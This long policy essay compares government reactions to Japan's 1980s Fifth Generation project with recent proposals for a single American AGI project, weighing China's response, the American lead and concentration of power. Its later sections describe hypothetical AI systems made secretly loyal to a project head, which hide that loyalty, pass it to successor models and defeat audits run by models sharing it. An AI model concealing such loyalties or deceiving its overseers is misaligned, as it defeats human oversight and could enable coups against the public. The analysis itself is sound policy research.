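A company paid $150,000 to join MCC, a fee that later rose to $1 million, and then funded only the research programmes that interested it. MCC's programmes covered computer-aided design, computer architecture, software and chip packaging. Companies that funded a programme received exclusive licences to its patents for three years. Members invested about $300 million over eight years. For much of its life MCC took no government money, and many founding members disliked the red tape that came with such funding.

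The Fifth Generation was only one reason for this cooperation. Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in memory chips, and in 1979, two years before MITI's announcement, the Defense Department had brought six large contractors into a programme to improve military chips, at a planned cost of $320.5 million. In 1982 forty companies founded another cooperative to fund semiconductor research at universities. American firms would probably have pooled some research even without MITI's announcement, but it may well explain why MCC's founders acted when they did and why they included computer architecture and software as well as chips.

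MCC's members also risked antitrust suits, because they were competitors working together. A company that lost such a suit normally had to pay three times the damage it had caused. Congress reduced the risk with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which gave research consortia some protection and limited their potential liability to the actual damage. More than 173 consortia registered between 1984 and 1991, according to Roland and Shiman. The law encouraged companies to do research together without merging, as MCC's members had begun to do a year earlier.

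The MCC consortium never included IBM, the largest American computer company. IBM and AT&T both declined to join, possibly because the Justice Department had only recently stopped scrutinising them. MCC's membership changed over time, and its board voted to dissolve it in June 2000. Fourteen small companies came out of its research.

### Strategic Computing

The largest American answer came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Defense Department. Its Strategic Computing Initiative spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the programme's history and later withdrew the funding. They interviewed many of the people involved but never got complete access to the agency's records.

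Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted more money for computing well before Japan's announcement, and had made a bigger budget a condition of taking over DARPA's computing office in 1979. He believed that chips, computers with many processors and artificial intelligence were all ready for large advances, and that years of low funding had left American universities with good ideas they could not pursue. The Japanese announcement gave him another argument. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not consider the Fifth Generation a major threat, given its technical approach and his belief that Japan mainly wanted machine translation. But he saw that it could help him get new money from Congress.

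The official reason for the programme changed from draft to draft. In September 1982 Kahn proposed spending $648 million to $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan, which he believed planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. By the draft of May 1983, he had replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the foreign threat. The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), dated that October, presented the programme as a way to meet "certain critical problems in defense". A historian who read only one of these documents could misjudge what caused the programme.

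Some of the alarm about Japan was real. Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense responsible for research, was especially worried about the Fifth Generation, and Cooper could appeal to a Congress already anxious about Japanese competition. Reagan's defence build-up was also making money available for many kinds of military technology. Kahn would probably have obtained some increase in funding without Japan, but a smaller or later one. The Fifth Generation was therefore a partial cause of Strategic Computing, and it contributed more to winning support for the programme than to the original idea.

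DARPA planned the programme centrally but left the research to others. Kahn drew it as a pyramid, with better chips at the base, new kinds of computer above them, AI software above those, and military uses near the top. These uses included an electronic assistant for air force pilots, battle-management software for the navy and robotic vehicles for the army. *Computer technology*, a review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that many companies and university groups took part. The May 1983 draft allocated 25 to 30 per cent of the money to universities and most of the rest to industry.

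A single DARPA programme could not have covered most American computer research. The federal government paid for about two-thirds of that research in the 1950s but only about 15 per cent by 1979, when Kahn took over his office. Private companies paid for much of the rest and decided what to study.

Strategic Computing never produced the machine intelligence DARPA had promised. Its managers dropped the weaker parts and continued the stronger ones under the name "high performance computing". Roland and Shiman still credit Strategic Computing with some remarkable technical successes, and they say the later programme kept much of its strategy but had a different goal.

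### Alvey and ESPRIT

Japan invited Britain to take part in its project, and a British government mission attended the October 1981 conference and explored collaboration. The mission concluded that Britain would do better to imitate the Japanese approach. In July 1982 John Butcher, a minister at the Department of Industry, told Parliament in a written answer that Britain already supported the relevant research "in a rather fragmentary way" (Hansard, 1982). He had appointed a committee under John Alvey, the senior technical director of British Telecom, to advise on what more to do.

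The link to Japan is clearest in Britain's case. Alvey (1983), in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*, wrote that the government had set up his committee in response to the Japanese programme. Lord Trefgarne, who announced the government's decision in the House of Lords on 28 April 1983, first spoke more generally of "overseas competition" and a request from British industry. When other members questioned him, he said that Japan was making a major national effort and that Britain clearly had to respond. He also admitted that he had no reliable figures for Japanese spending beyond those in the committee's report (Hansard, 1983).

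The Alvey Programme was to cost about £350 million over five years, of which the government would pay around £200 million. Universities would do £50 million of the research at public expense. Companies would do the other £300 million and pay for half of it. Alvey's committee had wanted the government to cover 90 per cent of the cost of some industrial projects, but ministers refused because they thought a company risking so little might lose interest in the results. The public money came from departments' existing budgets, so the programme did not increase total government spending.

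A small directorate in the Department of Industry coordinated the work, under a board of industrialists. Participants had to share know-how with their project partners and license results to others in the programme on reasonable terms, and sometimes to companies outside it. These rules spread knowledge among firms that continued to compete. Lord Avebury, speaking for the Liberals, asked whether Britain might still cooperate with Japan on particular projects. The government had no plans to do so, but Trefgarne did not rule it out.

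A British panel proposed spending $1.5 billion to carry the Alvey programme's results forward after its planned end in 1989, as The Scientist's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* reported. But Alvey's funding shrank from 1988 and other initiatives replaced the programme, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alvey Programme*.

The European Community's programme was ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology. Its first phase, from 1984 to 1988, had a budget of about 1.5 billion ECU, the Community's accounting currency, half of it from the Community and half from the participants. ESPRIT funded joint projects between companies, universities and research institutes in different member states. The Community renewed it several times, and the last phase ended in 1998.

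ESPRIT's connection with the Fifth Generation is looser. European officials certainly knew about the Japanese plan, since a copy of the 1981 preliminary report now in a British computing museum came from someone at the European Commission. But the Community had its own reasons for getting companies from different countries to work together, and American competitors worried officials at least as much as Japanese ones. British companies could take part in both ESPRIT and Alvey, and some were already in ESPRIT when Trefgarne spoke. Three European manufacturers, ICL, Bull and Siemens, also set up a joint research centre in Munich.

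### Reacting to an announcement

These governments all responded before they knew whether the Japanese machines would work. The British committee reported within a year of the Tokyo conference, and DARPA had a proposal with a budget by September 1982, when ICOT had barely opened. Stalin, by contrast, had much better information about the Manhattan Project but did far less with it until 1945. A state that is at peace and has money to spend may react to a rival's stated ambition alone.

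The Japanese announcement, however, was unusually believable. Japan had already taken large parts of the markets for cars, consumer electronics and memory chips, and people who had watched this were ready to believe computers would be next. Kahn cited memory chips in his first proposal. A similar announcement from a country without that record might have attracted little attention. Responding was also fairly cheap, at least compared with building a bomb, and it gave researchers and ministries money for work many of them already wanted to do.

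The governments that responded to the Fifth Generation project overestimated it. DARPA's programme alone cost about three times as much as the whole Japanese project, and Alvey's planned cost, including industry's share, was also higher than Japan's. This suggests that a government could set off a reaction by announcing an AI "Manhattan Project" long before it merged any companies, even if it never merged them.

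Roland and Shiman judge that the United States was ahead of Japan in virtually every important area of computer research when MITI announced the project. The objection to centralised AI usually concerns a lagging state that copies the leader. The Fifth Generation shows that a challenger can alarm a leader, but it is weaker evidence of whether a lagging country would have the money and skill to answer an American project.

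### Consortia, not single projects

MCC, Strategic Computing, Alvey and ESPRIT were not centralised projects. MCC's members kept their own laboratories and products. DARPA, Britain and the European Community paid separate organisations to do research, and none of them brought most of the leading researchers or computers under one management. Several of the programmes added new research groups and helped smaller firms get the results. Control over the computer industry did not become noticeably more concentrated.

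Like the programmes that answered it, the Fifth Generation was not centralised, so their structure is consistent with the claim that rivals copy one another. ICOT was a jointly funded research institute with a small share of Japan's spending on electronics research, and the companies behind it remained competitors. The British mission recommended imitating Japan, and Alvey did so fairly closely by combining public money with cooperation between companies. MCC also resembled the industrial research consortia that Japanese companies had been forming since 1956.

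Rivals may well have copied the structure of Japan's project, which happened to be loose. We cannot tell from this case what they would have done if Japan had merged Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC into a single state enterprise. They might have merged their own companies, or decided that Japan had made a mistake. American antitrust law would have been a serious obstacle to a merger. Congress relaxed it in 1984, but only to make joint research easier.

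### Who came out ahead

No country gained a lasting lead from any of these programmes. The Fifth Generation did not give Japan control of the computer market, and the United States did not get thinking machines from Strategic Computing. Many of the computers that overtook ICOT's were American, such as Sun's workstations and machines with Intel processors, but they came from commercial competition rather than a national plan for machine intelligence.

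Kahn and most of his colleagues had largely overlooked the personal computer, although Apple had introduced the Apple II in 1977 and IBM its own machine in 1981. Competition in that market eventually funded far more research than DARPA's billion dollars did. Because DARPA had left the computer industry alone, its mistake did the country little harm. If the United States had put most of its computer researchers into Kahn's programme in 1983, far fewer would have been free to work on the machines that succeeded.

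## The proposals for a single American AGI project

In the 1980s DARPA left the American computer industry spread across many organisations. By contrast, in 2024 and 2025 several people proposed or predicted a single national AGI project that would have the country's best researchers and most of its chips. Some never made clear whether they wanted to merge the leading companies or only give them a great deal of public money.

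### A forecast and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, an essay series published in June 2024, is the best known of these texts, and he presents it more as a forecast than as a proposal. He writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", and that the project will be under way in a few years. He does think the government will be needed, whichever party is in office, though he wishes it were otherwise. He expects the government to start taking AGI seriously as abruptly as it did Covid. In late February 2020, he recalls, almost nobody took the disease seriously, and the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted emergency money.

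In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Maxwell Tabarrok sets out the premises behind the forecast that national security agencies will take over AI research and the main data centres. According to the forecast, developers will spend a hundred times more, use a hundred times more compute and make their algorithms a hundred times more efficient, and they will also learn to get more out of the models they have. The resulting AI will be able to automate all cognitive jobs, and no country will be able to compete militarily without it. Tabarrok finds all of this believable, but he denies that a government takeover must follow. The forecast also assumes that the government can get what it wants only by running the research itself, and ordinary defence contracting suggests otherwise.

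Aschenbrenner writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race with China. *Against Racing to AGI* quotes the passage as a good summary of the case for racing. Someone who believes the stakes are this high will accept a considerable risk of provoking a Chinese project, especially if they expect China to start one anyway.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations between the two countries, published its annual report in November 2024. The report's first recommendation was a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign large multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked Congress to have the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", which gives government orders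 priority over others.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, described the effects of that rating in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. The government could not seize private property, but it would have first call on every chip Nvidia sold, the chips already in American data centres, the companies' models and electrical transformers. Ball thought this came close to giving it command-and-control powers over any resource the project needed.

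The government could use such powers to send most of the chips to one organisation or to supply five competing companies. The commission did not specify which. According to the news report *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, it stressed public-private partnerships, which could mean either. A reader in Beijing would still have seen the words "Manhattan Project" and "racing". Japan's 1981 announcement alarmed other governments even though it involved no merger.

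### What the commission left out

Ball complained mainly that the commission gave almost no reasons for the recommendation. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report, although one chapter discussed Chinese and American AI in some detail. He guessed that somebody had inserted the recommendation to test how people would react.

Ball doubted that large general-purpose models would provide a decisive military advantage. Many of the military uses the commission discussed, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, probably did not depend on them. He suggested that AGI might resemble electricity or the computer, which armies need but nobody thinks of as weapons, and that a Manhattan Project for electricity sounds odd. He also questioned whether AGI would require the enormous data centres that seem to justify state involvement.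 Developers were starting to get better results by letting models compute for longer when answering, which calls for a different kind of data centre.

The debate on that technical question has changed since 2024, but his practical questions are still good. He asked who would lead the project, whether the top companies would have to merge, and who would choose between their different technical approaches. Many of their researchers are not US citizens, and he wondered whether the government would let them stay. He also pointed out that the government was then investigating Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia for possible antitrust violations and trying to break up Google, which owned more compute than anyone. These questions bear on the American lead because losing a tenth of the researchers in a merger, or spending a year deciding whose method to use, could easily slow the work.

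In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely called the commission's evidence about China threadbare. The commissioner Jacob Helberg had claimed that China was racing to AGI, and Lovely asked why the report did not include the evidence for this. Weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the American frontier, and some people thought this proved Lovely wrong. He replied in a discussion titled *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* that having a strong AI company does not show that a state is racing. In his view, the United States was not racing to AGI either. Some American companies were, with varying government support, but this was far from a Manhattan Project. He was right to distinguish companies from states, because a company's progress is weak evidence of what its government would do if a rival centralised.

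Two texts from April 2025 developed the idea of a national project. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the consultancy Gladstone AI examined how to secure and supervise one, and discussed espionage and attacks on data centres at length. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital but thought the Manhattan Project too narrow a model. They preferred the Apollo programme, which they described as an effort by the whole society. An Apollo-style project might well leave the AI companies separate. It would also be very public, and Apollo was itself a race against a rival.

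### How a merger could change the lead

In a December 2024 note for Forethought, a research organisation, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar asked whether merging the Western projects would be a good idea. The note, which they call rough, analyses the Chinese response more carefully than any of the proposals do.

They use "centralising" to mean either merging all the existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. One of them added in the forum discussion below the note that only one project would do pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Requiring several companies to get permission before large training runs would not count as centralising. "Western" in practice means American, because the authors assume that AGI will come too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to build it first. They treat Google DeepMind as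 American because most of its data centres are in the United States.

They grant that a merger would reduce racing between American companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has some benefits, since it gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A participant in the discussion doubted this last point because he had seen no race to the top on safety in the previous year, and little sharing of research that companies could apply to their products.

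The race with China depends mostly on the size of the American lead. With a large lead, the United States can slow down later without falling behind, so speeding up now could reduce racing at the most dangerous stage. Davidson and Hadshar add that this works best if the winner takes everything and if both governments act rationally and perceive the lead accurately.

Pooling the country's compute should speed up American work and so lengthen the American lead. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer teams trying different ideas might reduce innovation. China might centralise too, and might do so faster and more efficiently. It could also try to steal the model weights or slow the American project down.

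Leaving theft and sabotage aside, the earlier sum for the lead needs one more term, for the American slowdown:

New lead = old lead + American speed-up − American slowdown − Chinese speed-up

Davidson and Hadshar give no formula or numbers for these effects, so the numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 48, a 12-month American lead. Merging the American companies saves 6 months through pooled compute but adds 3 through bureaucracy and disruption. If China centralises in response and saves 8 months, the American lead becomes 12 + 6 − 3 − 8 = 7 months.

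| Illustrative case | United States reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | month 36 | month 48 | 12 months |
| Merger, no Chinese response | month 33 | month 48 | 15 months |
| Merger, China saves 3 months | month 33 | month 45 | 12 months |
| Merger, China saves 8 months | month 33 | month 40 | 7 months |
| Merger that costs 8 months instead of 3, no Chinese response | month 38 | month 48 | 10 months |

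With these numbers, the merger extends the American lead only if China's response saves it less than 3 months. The American gain is small, so a modest response would cancel it. In the last row, the lead shrinks even though China does nothing, so a rival Chinese project is not the cause.

The table also shows that speeding up the American project doesn't extend how long the American government can wait and still build AGI first. The deadline is just before China builds it, in month 48 without a merger and month 40 if China responds strongly to one. A faster project can give American researchers more of the waiting time with very advanced systems, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Davidson and Hadshar think safety work is particularly valuable. But if China responds strongly, the researchers get less of that time too, 7 months instead of 12.

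### Would a merger speed up American work?

Several readers thought Davidson and Hadshar had overestimated how much centralisation would speed up American AI development. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that it would greatly slow progress. When asked whether the Manhattan Project had been slow, a participant replied that it wasn't a real test, because hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it. This is true of the United States but overlooks earlier British work.

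The same participant offered nuclear fusion as a better comparison. In the 1960s many groups tried different reactor designs and learned quickly. Then supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the government money for about half a century with a plan to build ever larger tokamaks, and progress slowed drastically. Another participant blamed the slow progress on the materials and electronics of the time, and suspected that the field had centralised because fusion was hard. A third replied that many of today's fusion companies use non-tokamak designs from the 1960s, which somebody could have tested much earlier. The exchange does not settle what caused the delay, but it shows how a central project can lose time by choosing one approach too early. The risk is greater for AGI if nobody yet knows which approach will work.

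Another reader stressed the importance of management. Progress in an AI laboratory depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, failed training runs and which ideas to pursue, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-run one. If five companies compete, the best-run company sets the pace, whereas a merged project has a single management that may not be the best of the five. One author tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow the work than to speed it up, but said that a very large increase in available compute could change that.

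A merger might also leave the project with more money. With no American competitor, it could charge customers far more than its models cost to run, and it could pay researchers less because they would have nowhere comparable to go. The reader who suggested this thought it might bring AGI sooner, though he admitted he was guessing. But researchers might respond to lower pay by leaving.

Some participants would welcome a slowdown because it would give safety researchers more time. Davidson and Hadshar listed bureaucracy as a reason the American lead might not grow, but acknowledged that it could also count in favour of centralising. In the formula, though, each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month unless China slows down too.

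### What would wake Beijing

The Chinese speed-up is the hardest term to estimate. It depends on how alarmed China's leaders would be and on what they could then do.

One participant questioned whether the merger itself would alarm China. He argued that China's reasons for racing or stealing weights should depend on how capable American models are, whoever owns them. A merged project should therefore be compared with separate companies at the same level of capability, even if the merged project gets there sooner. One of the authors replied that "the brute fact" of the US government pooling everything would matter on its own, because China would take it as a sign that AGI is the only thing that matters and that the United States wants to dominate. The participant found this plausible but thought it had little to do with rational self-interest, and the authors changed "incentive" to "motivation"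 in their text.

They may have conceded too much. The American government may well know more than China's about what the best American models can do, so if it stakes enormous sums on AGI, a sensible rival will conclude that it probably has good reasons. But the Soviet Union responded slowly to the Manhattan Project, which is a warning against relying on a rival to draw that conclusion, although the Soviet Union was at war at the time.

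The stated purpose of centralising would matter too. The same participant noted that Davidson and Hadshar assume the United States would centralise to beat China, when it might do so to make AI safe. They agreed that this would make a difference but thought the safety motive much less likely. The wording of the commission's recommendation supports their view.

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gathered some direct but slight evidence about Chinese reactions during a two-week trip to China. His notes, "Why a US AI 'Manhattan Project' could backfire", describe considerable technical competence there but a lack of funding and will. When he asked people what might trigger a wake-up, most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile American state project would be the fastest way, especially if its explicit goal was American dominance. Todd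 concluded that calls for such a project might easily be self-defeating, and that anyone who wants to keep the American lead should stay quiet and hope that nothing changes. If the United States goes ahead anyway, he thinks it needs much stricter export restrictions.

This evidence is thin because it rests on one traveller's account of conversations, and the answer that matters was a guess that most of the people he asked did not volunteer. Being in China does not make someone a good judge of what the party leadership would do. Still, the guess fits the reactions to Japan's Fifth Generation project, and the right question is the one it addresses: what would change Chinese policy from its position at the time.

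An alarmed China would still need the means to respond. Hyperdimensional quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who thought in 2024 that China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months, for example near the Three Gorges Dam, and fill it with a million Nvidia chips delivered over two quarters. He thought China had the electricity and construction capacity but had not made the effort to centralise. If he was right, centralising could greatly speed up China's AI development.

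Patel assumed that China could keep buying the chips, but Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks chips are what limits it. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for the advanced chips and memory that Chinese developers lack. Qian also doubts that large numbers of Chinese researchers in the United States will soon return home. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

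Qian is writing about what China would do if American developers slowed down, but her evidence also applies here. Merging Chinese companies would pool their existing chips without adding any. That could help a great deal if each company has too few for the largest training runs, which is one reason a country short of chips might gain more from centralising than a country with plenty. Nobody has published a good estimate of that gain, so 3 months and 8 months are both reasonable guesses for the Chinese speed-up. In the example above, a 3-month speed-up leaves the American lead unchanged, while an 8-month speed-up nearly halves it.

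### How sure Davidson and Hadshar are

Their best guess is that centralising would make the race with China worse, since China would speed up its own work and try harder to steal the model weights. They also think centralising is probably a bad idea overall, though mainly because of power concentration. They are not firmly committed to either view, and warn that anyone very confident that centralising would be good "shouldn't be".

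They list several ways they might be wrong. China might speed up less than the United States, because it has too little compute or because the American merger proves surprisingly efficient. Centralising would then lengthen the American lead and reduce racing. Regulation might fail to restrain competing American companies, which would make the alternative to a merger worse than they expect. Perhaps only a single project could protect its model weights, or somebody will design one that cannot abuse its power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10 per cent, and accept that a reader whose estimate is much higher might weigh everything differently.

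Their argument would also be pointless if centralisation were inevitable. They reply that rising costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily one, because two can survive as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies. One company might pull away from the others once AI takes over AI research, but the government could prevent this by making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. The government will surely want to be involved, but it can use contracts and partnerships instead of a single project.

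The longest exchange in the discussion was about how many projects there should be. One participant compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds safe and dangerous AIs, and argued that the world should draw as few times as possible if a single dangerous draw could be catastrophic and attacking is easier than defending. One of the authors answered that one responsible laboratory might rescue the rest, for instance by sharing a solution to the alignment problem or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems seek power. The same author later commented that they had become more worried about race dynamics but still thought two projects were probably better than one, and "two prob better than six".

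That remark complicates the objection to centralising. If an American merger provoked a Chinese one, two projects might replace five American companies and five Chinese ones. The plan for a single governable project would have failed, but anyone who accepts the urn argument should still prefer two draws to ten. The objection is therefore stronger against people who were counting on a longer lead than against those who only wanted fewer developers.

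### What the lead is for

Gwern asked advocates of a race what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave one answer in his September 2026 essay We Must Pace the Frontier. He wants AI companies to slow down, but in the passages that Qian quotes, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants that lead to be "as large as possible", so that democracies have room to slow down.

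Amodei is writing about American companies in general, but his reasoning also applies to a merger. If the United States can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, a merger that cut the lead from 12 months to 7 would shorten the longest possible pause by 5 months. Advocates of caution should therefore consider how China would respond before supporting a merger on safety grounds.

Qian replies that the lead may never feel large enough for the United States to slow down. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that the country needed stricter export controls, and measures to stop Chinese companies training their models on the outputs of American ones, so that it could get further ahead and slow down more comfortably. She asked them, "How far ahead is far ahead?" Nobody had a clear answer, and she thinks that in practice the answer is always "further".

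Qian blames a habit of judging the race by whatever makes China look strong. Chinese models have consistently been well behind American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. People who accept this still worry that China's electricity, engineers or data will soon let it catch up, or that it is better at putting AI to use in the economy. Qian argues that such worries often confuse a government's ambitions with its achievements, and resources with capabilities. Evidence that China is behind on one measure then does little to reassure people, because they can always turn to another. If she is right, people will always be able to argue that the US must get ahead before it slows down.

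Her argument does not refute Amodei's, because a country might need a lead in order to pause and still be unlikely to pause once it has one. He is describing how long a country could slow down without falling behind, and she is asking whether it would ever slow down.

Centralisation could make pausing development easier or harder. One participant in the forum discussion argued that a single project could more easily stop and investigate if its researchers saw early signs that a model was deceiving them. Another thought one project would be simpler to halt than several, because fewer people would have to agree. Davidson and Hadshar, however, fear that pausing at the crucial time would be politically harder for a project meant to beat China, even if centralisation had lengthened its lead. Its directors would have to tell Congress that they were stopping work they had described as essential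 to national survival while China continued its own.

A government that meant to use its lead could reduce this danger by deciding and announcing how many months would be enough before the project had a staff and a budget to defend. The commission's recommendation to Congress does not specify a number of months.

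## What two centralised projects do to the concentration of power

Davidson and Hadshar, in their note for Forethought, doubt the case for a single American project mainly because they worry it would concentrate power within the United States. A Chinese project set up in response would raise the same worry about China. But it might also stop either government from dominating the world, and so leave power less concentrated between countries.

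### How one project concentrates power

When several companies build frontier models, each employs people who could recognise misconduct at another and who have a commercial reason to expose it. Merging the companies into one project leaves few such people outside it. The merger also removes a reason for developers to prove that their models serve the public rather than themselves, since dissatisfied customers could not switch to a competitor.

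Outsiders would probably get worse models too. Competing companies sell good models early and cheaply because a rival will otherwise take their customers, while a single project could keep its best models to itself. Losing access to the best chatbot is a nuisance today, but as AI improved, a newspaper or an opposition party without it might be helpless against a government that had it.

The project would also grow closer to the executive. The US government will work with AGI developers however many there are, but a president can follow one organisation far more closely than six. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the state would find it harder to refuse each other, which Bostrom's double veto depends on both being able to do.

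How much a merger adds to the concentration of power depends on how concentrated the industry would be without one. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), only three companies had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, by April 2025. Rising costs may reduce the number of leading developers anyway, and merging two companies would add less concentration than merging six.

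### From a project to a coup

The coup report examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy to seize a state. They would need far fewer accomplices than past plotters did. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. The bomb projects depended on people too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. An AI project might eventually replace most of its researchers with its own models, and an army might replace soldiers with machines.

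Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves. Suppose an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. The head of state then gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

The loyalty could also be secret, so that a model appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. A project head who has replaced most staff with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would then build the same loyalty into its successors. Years later, the army might buy drones that run on one of those successors, and its inspectors would be looking for a loyalty hidden long before the purchase. Researchers have already trained models that conceal an objective until they can act on it, although Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still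 basic and easy to detect.

Even without disloyal machines in the army, a few people could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. They might hack military systems, secretly build their own weapons, or use superhuman political advice to win elections and then legally strip the courts of their powers. They would not need to control the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because other units stood aside.

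A single project makes secret loyalties in AI models harder to find. Outside auditors would have much weaker models than the project. The project could not reliably audit itself either, because the AI systems doing the audit might share the hidden loyalty. If several developers were about equally advanced, the government could use one company's models to monitor another's. With only one supplier, it could not do this, and a flaw in that supplier's models could affect every ministry and weapon that uses them at once.

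All of this concerns AI far more capable than anything available when the report appeared, and the report's scenarios are invented. The risk also exists in private companies, where a chief executive could insert a secret loyalty into an AI system as easily as an official could. Aschenbrenner would add that courts and constitutions have restrained governments for centuries. Hadshar doubts that they will continue to do so. She argues, in a podcast episode presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, that these checks developed to work at human speed and that a leader with a vast, fast AI workforce might bypass them.

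### Adding a second country

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of a rival starting its own centralised project. Here, "capture" means that a small group gains control of a country's leading AI and, through it, of the state. Suppose the chance of capture is 10 per cent in a country with a centralised project and 4 per cent in one with a dispersed sector, and that events in one country do not affect the other. The chance of at least one capture is then 1 minus the chance that both countries avoid capture.

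| United States | China | At least one capture | Both captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed | Dispersed | 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.8% | 0.16% |
| Centralised | Dispersed | 1 − 0.90 × 0.96 = 13.6% | 0.4% |
| Centralised | Centralised | 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19% | 1% |

The American merger adds 5.8 percentage points to the chance of at least one capture, and China's centralised project adds another 5.4. If the merger caused China to centralise, an American government that considered only the danger at home would overlook almost half of the increase it caused.

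Independence is a doubtful assumption. The same technical advance, such as AI that can do AI research, might reach both countries within months of each other and give both sets of leaders the same opportunity. A crisis between the two governments could bring emergency powers in both capitals. If captures tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than in the table, but the chance of both is higher. In the extreme case, where each country still has a 10 per cent chance of capture but neither is ever captured alone, the chance of at least one capture is 10 per cent, and so is the chance of both. A coup in one country might instead frighten the other into tightening its controls. If that ruled out a double capture, the chance of at least one would be 20 per cent.

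The figure for a dispersed sector may also differ between countries. Where a ruling party already controls the companies, they offer less protection against capture, and merging them changes less. If the Chinese figure was already 8 per cent before centralisation, the answering project would raise the chance of at least one capture by less than 2 points, from 17.2 to 19 per cent.

Centralising AI development could concentrate power further even in a one-party state. The Soviet party leadership could remove Beria in 1953 because it had people willing to arrest him. A ruler whose army and police were machines loyal to him might have nothing to fear from his colleagues. One person could then capture the party, which would be a real change even for people who already had no vote.

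### When a rival is a safeguard

The table counts every capture as equally bad. A dictator who rules one country still faces foreign governments, which can shelter his opponents or refuse to trade. A group that ruled the whole world would face no outside pressure, and Forethought thinks such a group could use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, explains how the first AGI project might gain that much power. The project's governing board would probably have the final say over what its AI obeys. If the AI then improved itself rapidly, the project might gain the most extreme form of decisive strategic advantage, with the ability to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.

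A private company is the least likely developer to get that far, because its own government has more force and can take it over in time. No domestic body has the same power over a government's own project. The note still prefers a government-led project to a private one, ideally one run jointly by several democracies, because company boards were not designed to hold political power. If one government runs the project alone, much of the restraint has to come from other countries, which could threaten war or withhold essential parts of the chip supply chain until the leader gave them access to its model weights.

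A rival centralised project could make this restraint much stronger, because the second government would have its own advanced models and experts who could recognise that the leader was about to pull away while there was still time to act. Suppose that an American project facing only dispersed Chinese companies has a 30 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but that with a centralised Chinese project the chance of either side gaining one is 10 per cent. Suppose also that the winner has a 10 per cent chance of having been captured by a small group. The chance of a small group ruling the world then falls from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, while the chance of at least one national capture rises from 13.6 to 19 per cent.

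In this example, a group that rules the world has first captured its own country, so the 13.6 and 19 per cent include those cases. Without them, the second project raises the chance of a capture that stays national from 10.6 to 18 per cent, or 7.4 percentage points, and lowers the chance of world rule by 2 points. On these numbers, the second project is an improvement if a world dictatorship is more than 3.7 times as bad as a national one. Most people would probably say it is much worse than that. The objection that centralisation overshoots warns of two concentrated projects instead of one, but on that view two would be better.

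This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed fall from 30 to 10 per cent. If AI can improve itself from human level to superintelligence in a few weeks, a rival seven months behind would not restrain the leading project. The second project would then add a risk of capture in China without making world rule less likely. If that improvement takes years, the second project could be an important restraint. Forethought says nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such an advance would be.

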